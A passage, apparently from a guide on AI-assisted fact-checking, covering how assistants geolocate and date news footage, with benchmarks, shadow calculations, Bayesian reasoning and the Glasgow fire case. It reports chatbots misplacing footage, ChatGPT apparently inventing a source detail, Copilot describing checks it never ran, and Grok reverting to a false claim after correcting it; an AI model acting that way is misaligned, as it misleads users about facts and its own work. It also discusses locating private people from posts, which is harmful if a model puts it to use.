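Stated confidence was mostly useless for catching the errors. Across all five models, 83.8% of the false acceptances came with a confidence of 0.8 or higher. The exception was Claude Opus 5, at 9.8%. Some models may be underconfident when they guess a location. In *GeoGuessBench*, o3 reported an average confidence of 69 but named the right country 93% of the time, though this is weak evidence because the benchmark is an anonymous hobby project.

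Zhang and Wang also tested what happens when the user says "I took this photo near X". The statement was true, but X was between 0.5 and 6 km from the spot. The models gave X as the photo's location about a quarter of the time, and more often when the photo was hard to place. Warning them that the user might be wrong improved accuracy by about 4 percentage points on the easier photos and made no clear difference on the harder ones. These results are another reason to withhold the caption until the model has proposed candidate locations.

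### Rubble, smoke and darkness

Holiday photos and Street View mostly show intact places in good light, and Zhang and Wang filtered their images for daylight. News footage often shows damaged places in poor light, and none of the tests above measures how much accuracy falls at night.

In *A Decade of PhotoMappers*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied photos of American floods, fires and storms that volunteers had located since 2017. Their best system, which matched the photos against street-level and satellite images, ranked the right location first for 40.9% of them and in the top ten for 69.5%. The share ranked first varied from 25% to 65% depending on the year, which suggests that a test on one set of disasters is a poor guide to the next. The system was specialized for this task and had a fixed set of reference images, so the numbers don't transfer to a chat assistant.

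Yin, Deuser and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decoding the Disaster* that collapsed buildings, floodwater, debris and blocked roads change how a place looks, which makes it hard to match footage to earlier pictures. They recommend comparing features that persist, such as the road layout and landmarks. After an earthquake, an assistant might use the curve of the road, a surviving minaret and the hills behind it. At night, it might have only the outline of the rooftops and the spacing of the street lights, which could match many streets. A slow pan can help because the assistant can combine details from several frames.

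Human checking remains valuable for locating footage. Volunteers in Li and colleagues' study located 457 images in three days during Hurricane Ian in 2022, and a separate team reviews submissions before anyone relies on them. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) reports that models do worse outside well-documented regions such as North America and Western Europe, so an assistant should be more cautious with footage from elsewhere.

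### Checking an event without exposing a person

The skill used to check a caption can also be used to find someone's home. Checking whether a bridge collapsed in the city a post names serves the public, but working out where a stranger lives from a photo of her kitchen window doesn't, and it can help a stalker. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide* lists identification, tracking and gendered threats among the risks. Even a picture with no people in it, such as one of an empty front garden, can be dangerous.

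The risk grows when someone combines many posts. In another part of its September study, Anthropic asked models to find the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of old tweets. At least one model reliably placed 135 of them within a kilometre. Most of those users had mentioned a dormitory, a venue or a street, but 17 had revealed their location only through clues such as dialect, local television and sports teams.

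Anthropic says it has added classifiers that block this kind of targeting, and Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that the company banned every account tied to the surveillance operations it had found. Some of the people behind those operations then moved to open-source models, so these measures offer only partial protection. Jiang and colleagues state that nobody should use their system to identify private individuals or infer sensitive personal locations.

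An assistant can reduce the risk to people's privacy by giving only as much location detail as it needs to check the caption. If a post says that a house fire happened in Leeds, the assistant can reply that the footage shows Bradford, without giving the street or house number. If a user wants to know where a private person took a selfie, the assistant should decline, even if the user calls the request fact-checking.

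Confirming the location of an eyewitness video often reveals the window or balcony the witness filmed from. In a war or under a repressive government, publishing that position could endanger the witness, so the assistant should describe where the event took place but not where the camera was.

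## Establishing when the footage was recorded

Chronolocation means working out when someone recorded the footage. It rarely gives an exact date. More often it gives two bounds:

earliest possible date ≤ recording date ≤ latest possible date

A claimed date is false if it falls before the earliest or after the latest date the footage could have been recorded, even if nobody ever finds the true date. If it falls within that range, it is possible but still needs evidence.

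### The latest and earliest possible dates

The earliest known copy gives the latest possible date, once the assistant has confirmed that the pictures match and the posting date is real. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* has a simple example. Some people shared a picture of a crowd as a London march on 16 May 2026, and others as a Shakira concert in Brazil on 2 May. The picture had been online since at least February, which ruled out both. (It also carried a watermark from Google's AI tools.)

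Things that have since disappeared can also give a latest date. If a building is standing in the footage, the recording predates its demolition.

Things that didn't exist before a known day, such as a finished building, a new vehicle model, a poster or a redesigned uniform, establish the earliest possible date. Most of these clues don't establish the latest possible date. A poster for a concert on 12 October shows that the footage is no older than the poster, but posters can hang for months after a concert. A new police uniform rules out the years before its introduction, but an old one is much weaker evidence of an earlier date because some officers may still be wearing it after the change.

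The assistant should look up a building's construction date rather than estimate it from appearance. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) tested how well models guess the age of buildings. Gemini 2.0 Flash came within five years for 58.4% of the buildings whose Wikipedia pages had the most views, but only 24.2% of those with the fewest, and most buildings in news footage aren't famous.

Dated reference pictures help when no record exists, but their upload dates, like that of the footage, show only the latest they could have been taken. Bellingcat's *Chronolocation* (2023) describes a photo of Prague's Old Town Square, posted on 11 October 2014 by an account under the cover name of a Russian military intelligence officer. A gallery in the background had three artists' names on its front. A picture uploaded on 17 June showed the same front, while pictures uploaded on 4 and 14 June showed only two names.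 Bellingcat concluded that the photo dated from between mid-June and 11 October. The June date is slightly uncertain, since whoever uploaded the 14 June picture could have taken it weeks earlier, and the gallery could have changed its front before the upload. Live broadcasts make better references, unless someone is streaming an old recording.

### A timeline that refutes a date without finding the true one

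In an invented example, a post from 4 May 2026 claims that a video shows a riot in a town's station square "last night". The assistant finds four pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Bound it gives | Interval so far |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmed copy went online on 20 November 2024 | Latest | Up to 20 November 2024 |
| Passengers are boarding at a tram stop that opened on 2 September 2023 | Earliest | 2 September 2023 to 20 November 2024 |
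| A wall has a poster for a concert announced on 5 August 2024 | Earliest | 5 August to 20 November 2024 |
| A shop still has the sign that workers removed on 30 October 2024 | Latest | 5 August to 30 October 2024 |

The first row is enough to refute the caption. If another account posts the same video as "June 2022", the tram stop refutes that date as well. The true date could still be any day within about twelve weeks. If a third account dates the video to 12 October 2024, the night of the concert, the assistant can say only that the date fits.

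With enough reference material, the interval can be short. Bellingcat dated a street photo from Istanbul that showed a mural on a construction hoarding and banners for a festival running from 28 September to 12 November, without a year. The artist had posted the mural in October 2015, but a street-level image from that month showed no banners. The building behind the hoarding reopened in September 2017, so the photo was from 2016. Live videos and news photos from that autumn showed that the banners had changed colour several times, and that the colours in the photo appeared only between 18 October and 10 November.

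### What a shadow can rule out

In sunlight, the length of a shadow gives the height of the sun. If a vertical object of height *h* casts a shadow of length *s* on level ground, the sun's elevation above the horizon is

elevation = arctan(*h* / *s*)

The sun's elevation depends only on the ratio of an object's height to the length of its shadow, so the assistant can measure both in pixels. In CyLab's *Shadow analysis #2*, a dustbin 388 pixels high has a shadow 394 pixels long, which gives an elevation of 44.56 degrees.

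The sun can climb only so high on a given day at a given place. Its maximum, at solar noon, is

maximum elevation = 90° − |latitude − declination|

The declination is the latitude where the sun is directly overhead at noon. It varies from about +23.4 degrees in June to −23.4 degrees in December, and in early March it is about −5 degrees.

Suppose a caption dates a video to early March, and a lamp post in the video casts a shadow as long as the post is tall. The sun is then 45 degrees above the horizon.

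| Claimed place | Maximum elevation | Shortest possible shadow | Is 45 degrees possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh, about 56° north | 90 − (56 + 5) = 29° | 1.8 times the height | No |
| Tel Aviv, about 32° north | 90 − (32 + 5) = 53° | 0.75 times the height | Yes |

The shadow rules out Edinburgh in early March, but it doesn't show whether the place or the date is wrong. The video could have been filmed in Edinburgh between late April and late August, when the sun reaches 45 degrees there. *Using the Sun and Shadows for Geolocating Photos and Videos*, a GIJN guide, uses the same relationship to rule out places when the time is known.

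The calculation assumes a vertical object and level ground. If the ground rises towards the tip of the shadow, the shadow is shorter and the sun seems higher than it is. But to produce the 45-degree reading in Edinburgh, the ground would have to rise at about 32 degrees, far more steeply than an ordinary street. Perspective is a bigger danger, because a shadow that points towards or away from the camera looks too short, which could lead an assistant to reject a true caption. Bellingcat's *Unsure When a Video or Photo was Taken?* (2021) therefore requires the object and its shadow to be roughly at right angles to the camera, and excludes footage with strong lens distortion.

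If the place and date are already known, a shadow can show the time of day. SunCalc, a website that simulates the sun's position, does the calculation. Bellingcat tested the method on a photo taken in Jerusalem in October 2019 and got 09:37, while the camera had recorded 09:43. For a video from Yemen, Bellingcat calculated 16:14 from a man's shadow that was 1.74 times his height. The ratio would have been 1.51 fifteen minutes earlier and 2.02 fifteen minutes later. Bellingcat recommends reporting a window of time rather than a single minute.

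The sun passes through the same elevation twice a day, once as it climbs and once as it descends, so elevation alone leaves two possible times. In the Tel Aviv example, the sun is at 45 degrees about an hour and three-quarters before and after solar noon. The shadow's direction shows which time is correct, because morning shadows there point west of north and afternoon shadows point east of north.

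The sun has the same elevation at a given time of day on two dates a year. Its declination, for example, is about −5 degrees around 8 March and again around 6 October, so it takes nearly the same path on both days. If the time is also unknown, many more dates fit. In *Shadow analysis #1*, CyLab added the sun's compass direction and arrived at 18 March 2025, at 13:13 local time. But the sun takes almost the same path around 25 September, so choosing between the two dates requires another clue, such as the state of the trees. Shadows also can't identify the year, because the sun's path barely changes from one year to the next.

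### Weather and season

Weather records are most useful for ruling out a date. A match proves little, since most places have many rainy afternoons a year. But if people in a video cast sharp shadows at midday and the nearest weather station recorded unbroken cloud and rain all day, the claimed date is doubtful. The assistant should look for hourly records from a nearby station, since a storm can hit one district and miss the next. Snow on the ground is better evidence than a shower because it usually covers a wider area and lasts longer.

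Plants can help narrow down the season. Bare deciduous trees are unlikely in northern Europe in July but normal in southern Argentina. Plants don't identify the year unless something in the scene has changed from one year to the next. EBU's *Mastering video verification and chronolocation for investigative journalism* recommends comparing vegetation or construction work with dated satellite images before analyzing shadows.

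### The order of events in several clips

When several people film the same event, the date and time of one clip can help date the others. Suppose clip A shows an intact bank window and clip B shows the same window broken. If B comes from a live broadcast at 15:10, A is from before 15:10, unless the bank replaced the glass that day. If clip C shows the same broken window and a police line that formed at 14:50, the window broke before C was filmed, but not necessarily before 14:50.

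The order of events matters most when a caption claims that one caused another. The caption "Protesters threw stones after police charged" could be false even if every clip is from the right place and day. To line up two recordings, the assistant can look for a moment visible in both, such as a flash or a falling sign. Sound is less precise because it takes about three seconds to travel a kilometre, so a distant camera records a bang late. An edited compilation may also show events out of order, so the assistant should treat each shot between cuts as a separate clip.

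Some models are poor at ordering pictures by sight. *Order Matters* (2026) tested two open models on image sequences in which neighbouring pictures had been swapped. When the second and third pictures were swapped, Gemma-4-31B was right in 69% of its valid answers and Qwen3.6-27B in 54%, only slightly better than chance. An assistant should therefore name the change that establishes the order, such as the change in the window, so that someone else can check it.

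### Events that happen again

Footage of recurring events is the hardest to date, because the place, the crowd and the slogans may be the same each time. "Unite the Kingdom" marches took place in London on 13 September 2025 and 16 May 2026. In Full Fact's trial, ChatGPT and all three Gemini models mistook a video of the September march for one of the May march.

At least two real clips from September 2025 were shared as footage of the May march. One showed a crowd crossing Westminster Bridge. In *Video of 2025 Unite the Kingdom protest shared as last weekend's march*, Full Fact reports that the May march stayed north of the Thames, while the September march began south of the river and crossed that bridge. It also found the same clip in posts from September 2025. Either fact refutes the caption, so the route would have been enough without an older copy.

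Full Fact (2026) also traced the other clip, an aerial view with a Guardian watermark, to the September march. Police estimated 110,000 to 150,000 people in September and about 60,000 in May, but those totals are weak evidence for dating a single shot because a tightly framed view of the smaller march can look just as full.

Grok has also mistaken new footage for old. On 13 September 2025, the Metropolitan Police posted a new video of that day's clashes. Grok told users it appeared to show an anti-lockdown protest in Trafalgar Square on 26 September 2020. Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ rally* (2025) identified a statue in the video that stands at another junction, about five minutes' walk away. The statue disproves Grok's location but not its year, since it was there in 2020 too. The evidence for the date came from the police, who said the video was filmed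 shortly before 3 p.m., and from other people's videos of the same spot, posted the next day.

To tell two editions of an event apart, an assistant should list what changed between them, such as routes, stages, dated banners and roadworks, and look for those differences in the footage. Number plates can also help, since British cars with "26" plates didn't appear until March 2026. So can shadows. In London at solar noon, when shadows are shortest, a lamp post's shadow is about 1.1 times its height in mid-September and about 0.6 times in mid-May. A shadow on level ground that is clearly shorter than the post would rule out mid-September, but a longer one could come from either month unless the time of day is known.

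### How well models date images

In *Seeing Time* (2026), Zhou, Qing and colleagues asked models for the year of 1,028 photos from 1952 to 2025, after removing pictures with a visible year. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact year for 55.6% and was off by 1.9 years on average. GPT-5.2 gave the exact year for 41.0% and was off by 3.6 years on average. Always answering 2012 would have given an average error of almost ten years, so the models clearly picked up useful clues. But an error of a year or two is far too large to tell the two London marches apart.

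The same study found that models treat black-and-white pictures as old. Given two colour photos, GPT-5.2 chose the older one 77.0% of the time. This fell to 56.8% when the researchers turned the newer photo grey, and rose to 86.3% when they turned the older one grey. Gemini 2.5 Pro was affected much less. Across five open models, the average gap between the two grey conditions was 48.5 points. It fell to 27.5 points when the researchers asked the models whether they would give the same answer with the colours swapped. A filter on a reposted video could mislead an assistant in the same way.

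High confidence didn't reliably indicate the right year. When Qwen3-8B gave a confidence of 95 to 99, its answer was the exact year in 58% of cases and within three years in 82%. These answers were still much more accurate than its less confident ones, so its confidence could help rank guesses but not confirm a date.

Models also struggle with the month and hour. Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSpot*, used 1,455 photos from 80 countries, with few landmarks or signs, and compared models with geology and geography graduates:

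| Task | Best model | GPT-5.2 | Graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season | 65.8% (o4-mini) | 47.2% | 86.6% |
| Month | 48.2% (o4-mini) | 19.2% | 46.1% |
| Time within one hour | 33.7% (GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking) | 29.4% | 57.9% |

Some models confused sunrise with sunset, which can put the estimated time off by about eleven hours. For night scenes, models guessed common evening times such as 20:30. Autumn was the hardest season for every model, and all were overconfident on the more precise questions about time.

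For news, the exact day often matters. *NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on New York Times photos without reverse image search. The models gave the exact date for 0.8% to 3.2% of the photos. Giving them three articles from a news collection raised the best result to 4.8%. The articles often moved a wrong date closer to the truth, but in a sample of 50 photos they also made six correct locations wrong and corrected only five wrong ones. An assistant that finds an article about a similar event still has to match it to the footage.

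Knowing the location may not help a model much with the date. *GTPred* (Li, Chen and Wang, 2026) covers 370 photos from more than 120 years. Supplying the location slightly improved GPT-5.1's combined score for its year and reasoning but lowered GPT-4.1's. The location becomes useful when the assistant looks up what changed there.

Newer models have replaced most of the ones in these tests and may well do better. None of the tests gave the models all the tools an investigator would use. Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat wrote in April 2025 that models had "improved dramatically" at dating and locating images since 2023, but that people still had to check the results (quoted in Willison, 2025).

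### Why a model may guess an older event

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The model may have been trained on thousands of pictures of earlier protests on a street but none of last week's. If it relies on its training data alone, it can only match new footage to an older event. This could explain why Grok dated a new police video to 2020, though nobody outside the company can confirm it.

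Telling the model today's date may not fully solve the problem. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked models for the current year and tested whether they continued phrases such as "In 2024 there" with "was" or "is". The year at which 13 models switched from past to present or future tense was, on average, about ten months from their training cutoff. Stating a different year in the prompt changed the answer to the direct question in 94.6% of cases, but moved the tense switch to that year in only 1.7%.

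The study used only text, so it doesn't show that the same thing happens with photos. A bias towards earlier dates also can't explain why four models dated the September 2025 march to May 2026. The caption or recent news coverage may have suggested the newer event. An assistant should have the current date and search for recent events as well as old ones. It should test every candidate event, including the one in the caption, against the date bounds and the details in the footage.

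## Reaching a verdict without overclaiming

After these checks, the assistant may have an older copy, a matching street and a range of possible dates. It then has to give one of three verdicts on each caption claim:

- **Supported:** evidence that doesn't depend on the caption fits the claim and rules out the likely alternatives.
- **Refuted:** at least one confirmed fact is incompatible with the claim.
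- **Unresolved:** the evidence does neither.

A claim isn't supported just because nothing contradicts it. In the invented example of the Lisbon clip, suppose the street matches the one outside the health ministry and four people posted their own recordings of the scene that night. This supports the caption's place and date. But the white smoke could come from a flare, so the tear gas claim is unresolved. The pay cut claim is also unresolved until the assistant finds a record of the cut.

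One refuted claim is enough to reject the caption if the error changes the caption's meaning, so the assistant shouldn't average the verdicts on individual claims into "mostly true". If no claim is refuted but an important one is unresolved, the caption as a whole is unresolved. The answer should still say which parts the evidence supports.

An event may have happened even if the footage said to show it is of something else. In March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, people shared a video of a burning house as proof that a missile had killed the Israeli prime minister's brother. Full Fact's *Footage of US fire falsely claimed to show Netanyahu home* (2026) places the house in New Jersey. The location didn't settle whether the brother had died, so Full Fact addressed that separately, reporting that there was no evidence of his death and that the Israeli military called the claim incorrect.

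### Recovering the true context first

COVE (short for "COntext and VEracity") first works out what a picture shows and then compares the caption with that, rather than looking directly for conflicts between the caption and the picture. It builds on 5Pils, a dataset of images that fact-checkers based in India, Kenya and South Sudan had investigated, and on a simpler program that the dataset's creators tested on those images.

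The 5Pils program ran a Google reverse image search, picked the three most relevant pages, and had a language model answer questions about the picture's source, date, location and motive. The search found a readable page with a matching picture for 66.2% of the images known to have one. Tonglet and colleagues sorted GPT-4's answers for 100 images. About 32% were at least partly correct, and in another 20% GPT-4 correctly reported that there wasn't enough information. In about 10%, it gave no answer although one was available. Irrelevant evidence led to wrong answers in 18% of cases, and misreading the picture did in only 4%.

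COVE gathers more evidence and adds a verdict:

1. It collects the captions or titles of web pages with the same picture, Wikipedia entries that seem to match it, and automatic descriptions of what it shows.
2. The language model Llama 3 fills in seven items: source, date, location, motive, people, things and event. It writes "Unknown" if the evidence contains no answer.
3. If the date or location is missing, COVE tries to derive it from the other items. A known event, for example, may have a date on Wikipedia.
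4. Llama 3 compares the caption with the seven items and gives a verdict.

Tonglet and colleagues tested COVE on two datasets. NewsCLIPpings pairs news photos with either their own captions or captions from other photos. 5Pils-OOC has 624 images that fact-checkers had investigated. Each image appears twice, once with the false caption it circulated with and once with a true caption that GPT-4 wrote from the fact-checkers' findings. Guessing would score about 50% on either dataset. AITR and SNIFFER are earlier systems that give a verdict without recovering the full context.

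| System | Accuracy, NewsCLIPpings | Accuracy, 5Pils-OOC | False captions caught, 5Pils-OOC | True captions accepted, 5Pils-OOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITR | 93.5% | 52.6% | 23.9% | 81.4% |
| SNIFFER | 88.4% | 56.3% | 26.1% | 86.4% |
| 5Pils program, then Llama 3 | 77.2% | 55.7% | 68.6% | 42.8% |
| COVE | 86.7% | 58.2% | 83.3% | 33.0% |
| COVE, given the true context | 95.1% | 95.9% | 92.1% | 99.7% |

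COVE was the most accurate of the four on the fact-checked images, but its accuracy of 58.2% isn't much better than guessing. It caught most false captions largely because it rejected most captions, including two-thirds of the true ones. Only about 55% of the captions it rejected were false, compared with half of all captions in the dataset.

The last row is more encouraging, because Llama 3 was right 95.9% of the time when it had the correct context. That figure somewhat overstates its accuracy, since GPT-4 wrote the true captions from the same facts, but Llama 3 also caught 92.1% of the real false captions. When Tonglet and colleagues analyzed COVE's errors on fact-checked images, they traced 57.1% to wrong context items, 36.9% to missing ones, and only 1.2% to the final comparison. An assistant should therefore put most of its effort into recovering the facts.

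The middle step also helps catch false captions. On a sample of news photos, Llama 3 caught 89.8% of them when given the seven items and 60.7% when given the raw evidence, though it accepted more true captions with the raw evidence.

COVE never abstains, because when Llama 3 returns "Unknown", COVE substitutes the label it gives most often. It rejected about three-quarters of the captions in 5Pils-OOC, so some of the true captions it rejected may be ones Llama 3 had labelled "Unknown". An assistant should instead tell the user when it can't reach a verdict. It would probably also recover the facts better than COVE, since newer models outperform Llama 3 and COVE ignored the publication dates of the pages it found.

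The recovered context may also be more useful to people than a bare verdict. Six students judged 90 new captions for 30 news photos, first unaided and then with help. Accuracy rose from 34.4% to 85.6% in the group that received COVE's context, and from 38.9% to 60.0% in the group that received SNIFFER's explanations, which mostly covered what was wrong with an earlier caption. The study was small, it used only photos on which the system had already caught one false caption, and calling every new caption false would have scored about 76%. Still, someone who learns that a photo shows Malta, rather than only that it doesn't show Indonesia, can use that to check the next caption.

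### How far one search result should move the verdict

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a caption is true before the assistant searches. An apparent older copy turns up for 60% of false captions. It also turns up for 5% of true ones, because a page has the wrong date or the search returns a lookalike. For 1,000 such posts, the results would be:

| | Apparent older copy | No older copy | Total |
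|---|---|---|---|
| True caption | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| False caption | 360 | 240 | 600 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

If the search finds an apparent copy, the chance that the caption is true follows from Bayes' rule:

P(true | copy) = P(copy | true) × P(true) / P(copy) = 0.05 × 0.40 / 0.38 ≈ 0.05

If the search finds nothing, the chance that the caption is true rises from 40% to only about 61% (380 / 620), because the search misses so many false captions. A hit lowers the chance to about 5%.

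If 5% of true captions produce a false hit, about one rejection in 20 would still be wrong, so the assistant has to compare the pictures and check the page's date. If those checks cut false hits to 0.5% of true captions without losing any real copies, about 0.6% of rejections would be wrong.

The starting figure also matters. If the post comes from a photographer with a good record, the assistant might start at 80%, and the same unchecked hit would lower that only to 25%. The starting figure shouldn't come from fact-check archives, where true captions are rare.

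A failed search means even less when the footage is new. Full Fact's *Video of motorcycle fire in China shared as Iranian attack* concerns a recent fire in Chongqing that people passed off as Tel Aviv. AFP's *Footage of deadly Hong Kong building fire falsely linked to strikes* (2026) traces another "Tel Aviv" video to reports from 2025. That older copy refutes the caption, but the Chongqing video may have had none to find. If the search could find an older copy for only 10% of false captions, finding nothing would raise the chance that a caption is true from 40% to just 41%.

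Whether to answer or abstain depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a false debunk does ten times as much harm as declining to answer, the assistant should call a caption false only when the chance that it is true is below one in ten. If that chance is 5%, the assistant could reject the caption, but if it is 25%, it should report the apparent copy and keep checking. An assistant will rarely have such exact numbers, and it shouldn't put "5.3%" in a reply as if it had measured it.

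### When many posts are one source

Bayes' rule also shows why counting copies as separate evidence leads an assistant to overclaim. Suppose a post that calls a clip "confirmed" is three times as likely to appear if the caption is true as if it is false. One such post raises the chance that the caption is true from 40% to 67%. If the assistant treats five such posts as independent, it triples the odds five times and gets 99.4%. But if four of the accounts copied the fifth, the correct figure is still 67%.

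This kind of copying is common in a war. On 7 March 2026, an X account called GPX Press described a video as "confirmed" footage from Tel Aviv. According to Alt News' *Footage from Philadelphia plane crash site falsely viral as confirmed visuals*, users reshared the post over 4,700 times. The video shows the site of a plane crash in Philadelphia in early 2025, and Alt News had already checked it twice. The reshares were evidence only that the post was popular.

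Identical wording, a shared typo, the same crop or the same logo suggests that one post is a copy of another. For each source, the assistant should ask how its author could know where the footage came from. Two witnesses who filmed a fire from different corners are independent sources, but two newspapers that printed the same agency report count as one source, as do ten articles that repeat one fact check.

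COVE accepts a caption without further checks if the same words already accompany the same picture on another page. This is reasonable for archived news photos, but a false caption that has gone viral would also pass.

### The Glasgow fire

On Sunday 8 March 2026, a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station. Late that night, a video of it began to circulate with the caption "Firefighting efforts continue in Tel Aviv, aglow from Iranian missiles", according to EBU Spotlight's *False claims of assassinations and fires*. The footage was real and recent, but the caption gave the wrong city and cause.

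Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) records two errors about the same fire. When X users asked Grok about a video of it, Grok answered that firefighters were tackling a blaze in a Tel Aviv building. When another user asked about a real photo from the scene, Grok repeatedly called it AI-generated.

Full Fact also included the video in its trial of chatbots. Grok again placed it in Tel Aviv. ChatGPT said it "matches footage first posted by Israeli outlet N12" on 26 October 2024, showing a fire in a residential building on Corkidi Street in Tel Aviv. Gemini 2.5 Pro also called it old footage.

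There was a fire on Corkidi Street that day. Duke (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show Fire At Tel Aviv Munitions Storage Building*, traced a different video to it, filmed from a balcony and reposted on the first day of the war. ChatGPT probably confused the two fires, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that. Duke doesn't mention N12, so ChatGPT either took that detail from somewhere else or made it up. A user who believed the answer would have rightly rejected the missile story but still thought the video showed Tel Aviv.

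Full Fact established where the clip was filmed by matching it to a video from Vyro Media that the BBC had also used. For the photo, it identified the street near the station and compared details with other images and reports from the scene.

The fire was only hours old, so no older copy could have refuted this caption, but a search for other large fires that night could have found the right event. Verma (2026), in *Dozens of Trains Cancelled After Fire Breaks Out Near Glasgow Central Station*, reported the Glasgow fire at 10:08 p.m. local time on 8 March (3:38 a.m. on 9 March in India).

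A sound answer would have changed as the evidence came in:

| What the assistant has found | "Tel Aviv" | "Iranian missiles" | What it should tell the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the post and copies of it | Unresolved | Unresolved | The video shows a large building fire. Nothing except the caption places it in Tel Aviv. |
| An article about the 2024 fire on Corkidi Street | Unresolved | Unresolved | The same, unless a side-by-side comparison shows that the two clips match (they don't). |
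| News of a large fire in Glasgow that night | Unresolved | Unresolved | This may be the Glasgow fire, but the assistant hasn't matched the footage yet. |
| The same clip from Vyro Media or the BBC | Refuted | Refuted | No, this is the fire near Glasgow Central Station. |

Even the last answer has limits. EBU Spotlight reports that the fire began in a vape shop, but this doesn't identify the cause, so the assistant can rule out missiles without saying what did start the fire. EBU Spotlight also describes the fire as engulfing the station, while Full Fact describes a fire in a building near it, so "near the station" is the safer wording until the assistant has checked. These reports also don't establish whether missiles hit Tel Aviv that night.

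### Writing the answer

The first sentence should answer the user's question. "No, this is Glasgow" is a better opening than three sentences about how the assistant searched. If the main point is unresolved, the first sentence should say so, as in "I can't tell where this was filmed."

An assistant that says how confident it is should also give its evidence. "Probably Melby, because the side street next to the bank matches" gives the user something to check, which "I'm 85% confident" doesn't. Giving the evidence also exposes weak reasoning. An assistant that has to write "probably Venice, because of the words on a shirt" may notice that those words are weak evidence of the location.

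The answer should report only checks that the assistant made, unlike Copilot's answer about the Myanmar photo. A developer can have the model compare its draft with the log of tool calls. If the draft mentions three searched frames and the log has only one, the draft is wrong. The answer should also include failed checks, such as a link that didn't open, when they matter.

If a question remains unresolved, the assistant should say what would settle it. For example, "A longer version of the clip might show the street sign" is more useful than "More research is needed", which could follow any answer.

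If the user objects, the assistant should ask what the objection is based on. It should reopen the verdict if the user provides a link to an earlier copy, points out an overlooked sign or shares the original file, but not if the user just repeats "you're wrong". A user who says "I filmed this" has offered some evidence, and the assistant can ask for a second clip from the same spot. If the assistant changes its verdict, it should say what it got wrong and which new fact changed the answer. Grok eventually apologized for misidentifying the Glasgow video, but after a similar correction about a photo from Gaza, it went back to the false story the next day.

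The difference is easiest to see in three invented replies about the Glasgow video. In each case the assistant has found the BBC's copy and compared the two. The first reply is overconfident:

> This video is fake. It's an old clip from 2024 that fact-checkers have debunked many times. Tel Aviv was not hit last night.

The second hedges too much:

> Videos are hard to verify during a conflict. This one may show Tel Aviv, but it could also come from another place or time. I suggest checking several reliable sources.

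The third is about right:

> No, this is Glasgow, not Tel Aviv. The BBC used the same clip in its coverage of the fire near Glasgow Central Station on 8 March (link), and the building and street match. So the video isn't evidence of a missile strike. I haven't checked whether missiles hit Tel Aviv that night.

The first reply correctly rejects the caption, but everything else in it is wrong or unsupported. The second is arguably worse for the user, because the assistant knew the answer and withheld it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* treat both habits as faults, describing a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that cut unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing".

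### Should assistants give verdicts at all?

Many fact-checkers would prefer that AI assistants didn't give verdicts. Full Fact accepts that some people may find chatbots a useful starting point, but argues that they can't replace fact-checkers or human judgment. It advises people to go beyond chatbots and compare several primary sources. Tonglet and colleagues report that fact-checkers doubted automated truth scores would work well on real cases and saw a risk of publishing wrong verdicts, but were interested in tools that supply evidence and context. COVE is meant only as an aid to a human expert.

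On this view, an assistant asked about the Glasgow video should return the BBC page and leave the judgment to the user. COVE rejects two-thirds of true captions, which supports some caution, because a system that makes that many mistakes shouldn't tell the public what is false.

The main argument for giving a verdict is that people often can't wait for a fact check. The Tel Aviv caption was spreading late on 8 March, and Full Fact published its check on 9 March. People had to decide overnight whether to believe or share the video. Many posts never get a fact check, and most users don't have a fact-checker's tools or patience. If the assistant declines to answer, they still have to make up their minds, often with only the caption to go on.

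Good context often amounts to a verdict, so the two sides are closer than they seem. An assistant that says "the BBC used this clip in a report from Glasgow" has already refuted a caption that places it in Tel Aviv. The students who used COVE's context judged most of the new captions correctly without being given a verdict on them. Whether the user can check the answer matters more than whether it includes an explicit verdict.

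A reasonable rule is for the assistant to give a verdict only when it can link to the evidence that decides it, and otherwise to offer leads, labeled as such. The assistant will withhold some correct answers this way, and many users won't open the link. But anyone who doubts the answer can test it, and a developer can check whether the linked page contains the footage.

Warnings of immediate danger need an exception. If someone asks whether a missile video is real while sirens are sounding, the assistant should first tell them to follow the official alerts, because they may need to shelter even if the caption is false or unverified.

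### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic treats honesty as close to an absolute rule. Claude should be "calibrated", which includes not conveying more or less confidence than it has, even when the evidence conflicts with an official body's position. So when Claude checks a video's caption, it should weigh a government's statement as evidence, but that statement alone doesn't settle whether the caption is true.

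The constitution also forbids creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. An assistant would create one by replying "the footage is authentic" to someone who asks about the Manila clip with the Houston caption. The constitution criticizes excessive hedging as "epistemic cowardice", which means being deliberately vague to avoid controversy or to placate people. It warns that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, which counts against refusing all verdicts. But it also asks Claude to encourage independent thinking, because a model that talks to so many people can have an outsized effect on what they believe.

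OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks its rules by authority. In an early 2025 version, as described by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" are user-level rules. "Express uncertainty" is only a guideline, the lowest rank, so other instructions can override it more easily. Anthropic instead includes calibration in its definition of honesty. On paper, that gives a Claude model less freedom to sound surer than it is when a developer wants punchy answers.

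OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) shows the kind of wording the company wants with an example of a user who gets dizzy when standing up and asks what is wrong. The acceptable reply explains what typically causes such dizziness and when to see a doctor, while the unacceptable one states a diagnosis. The example comes from the rules on medical advice, but the same distinction applies to saying "this matches a street in Melby" rather than "this is Melby". In August 2026 OpenAI updated the Spec to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes matter for captions, since a false caption is a false premise and many assistants can't search with an image.

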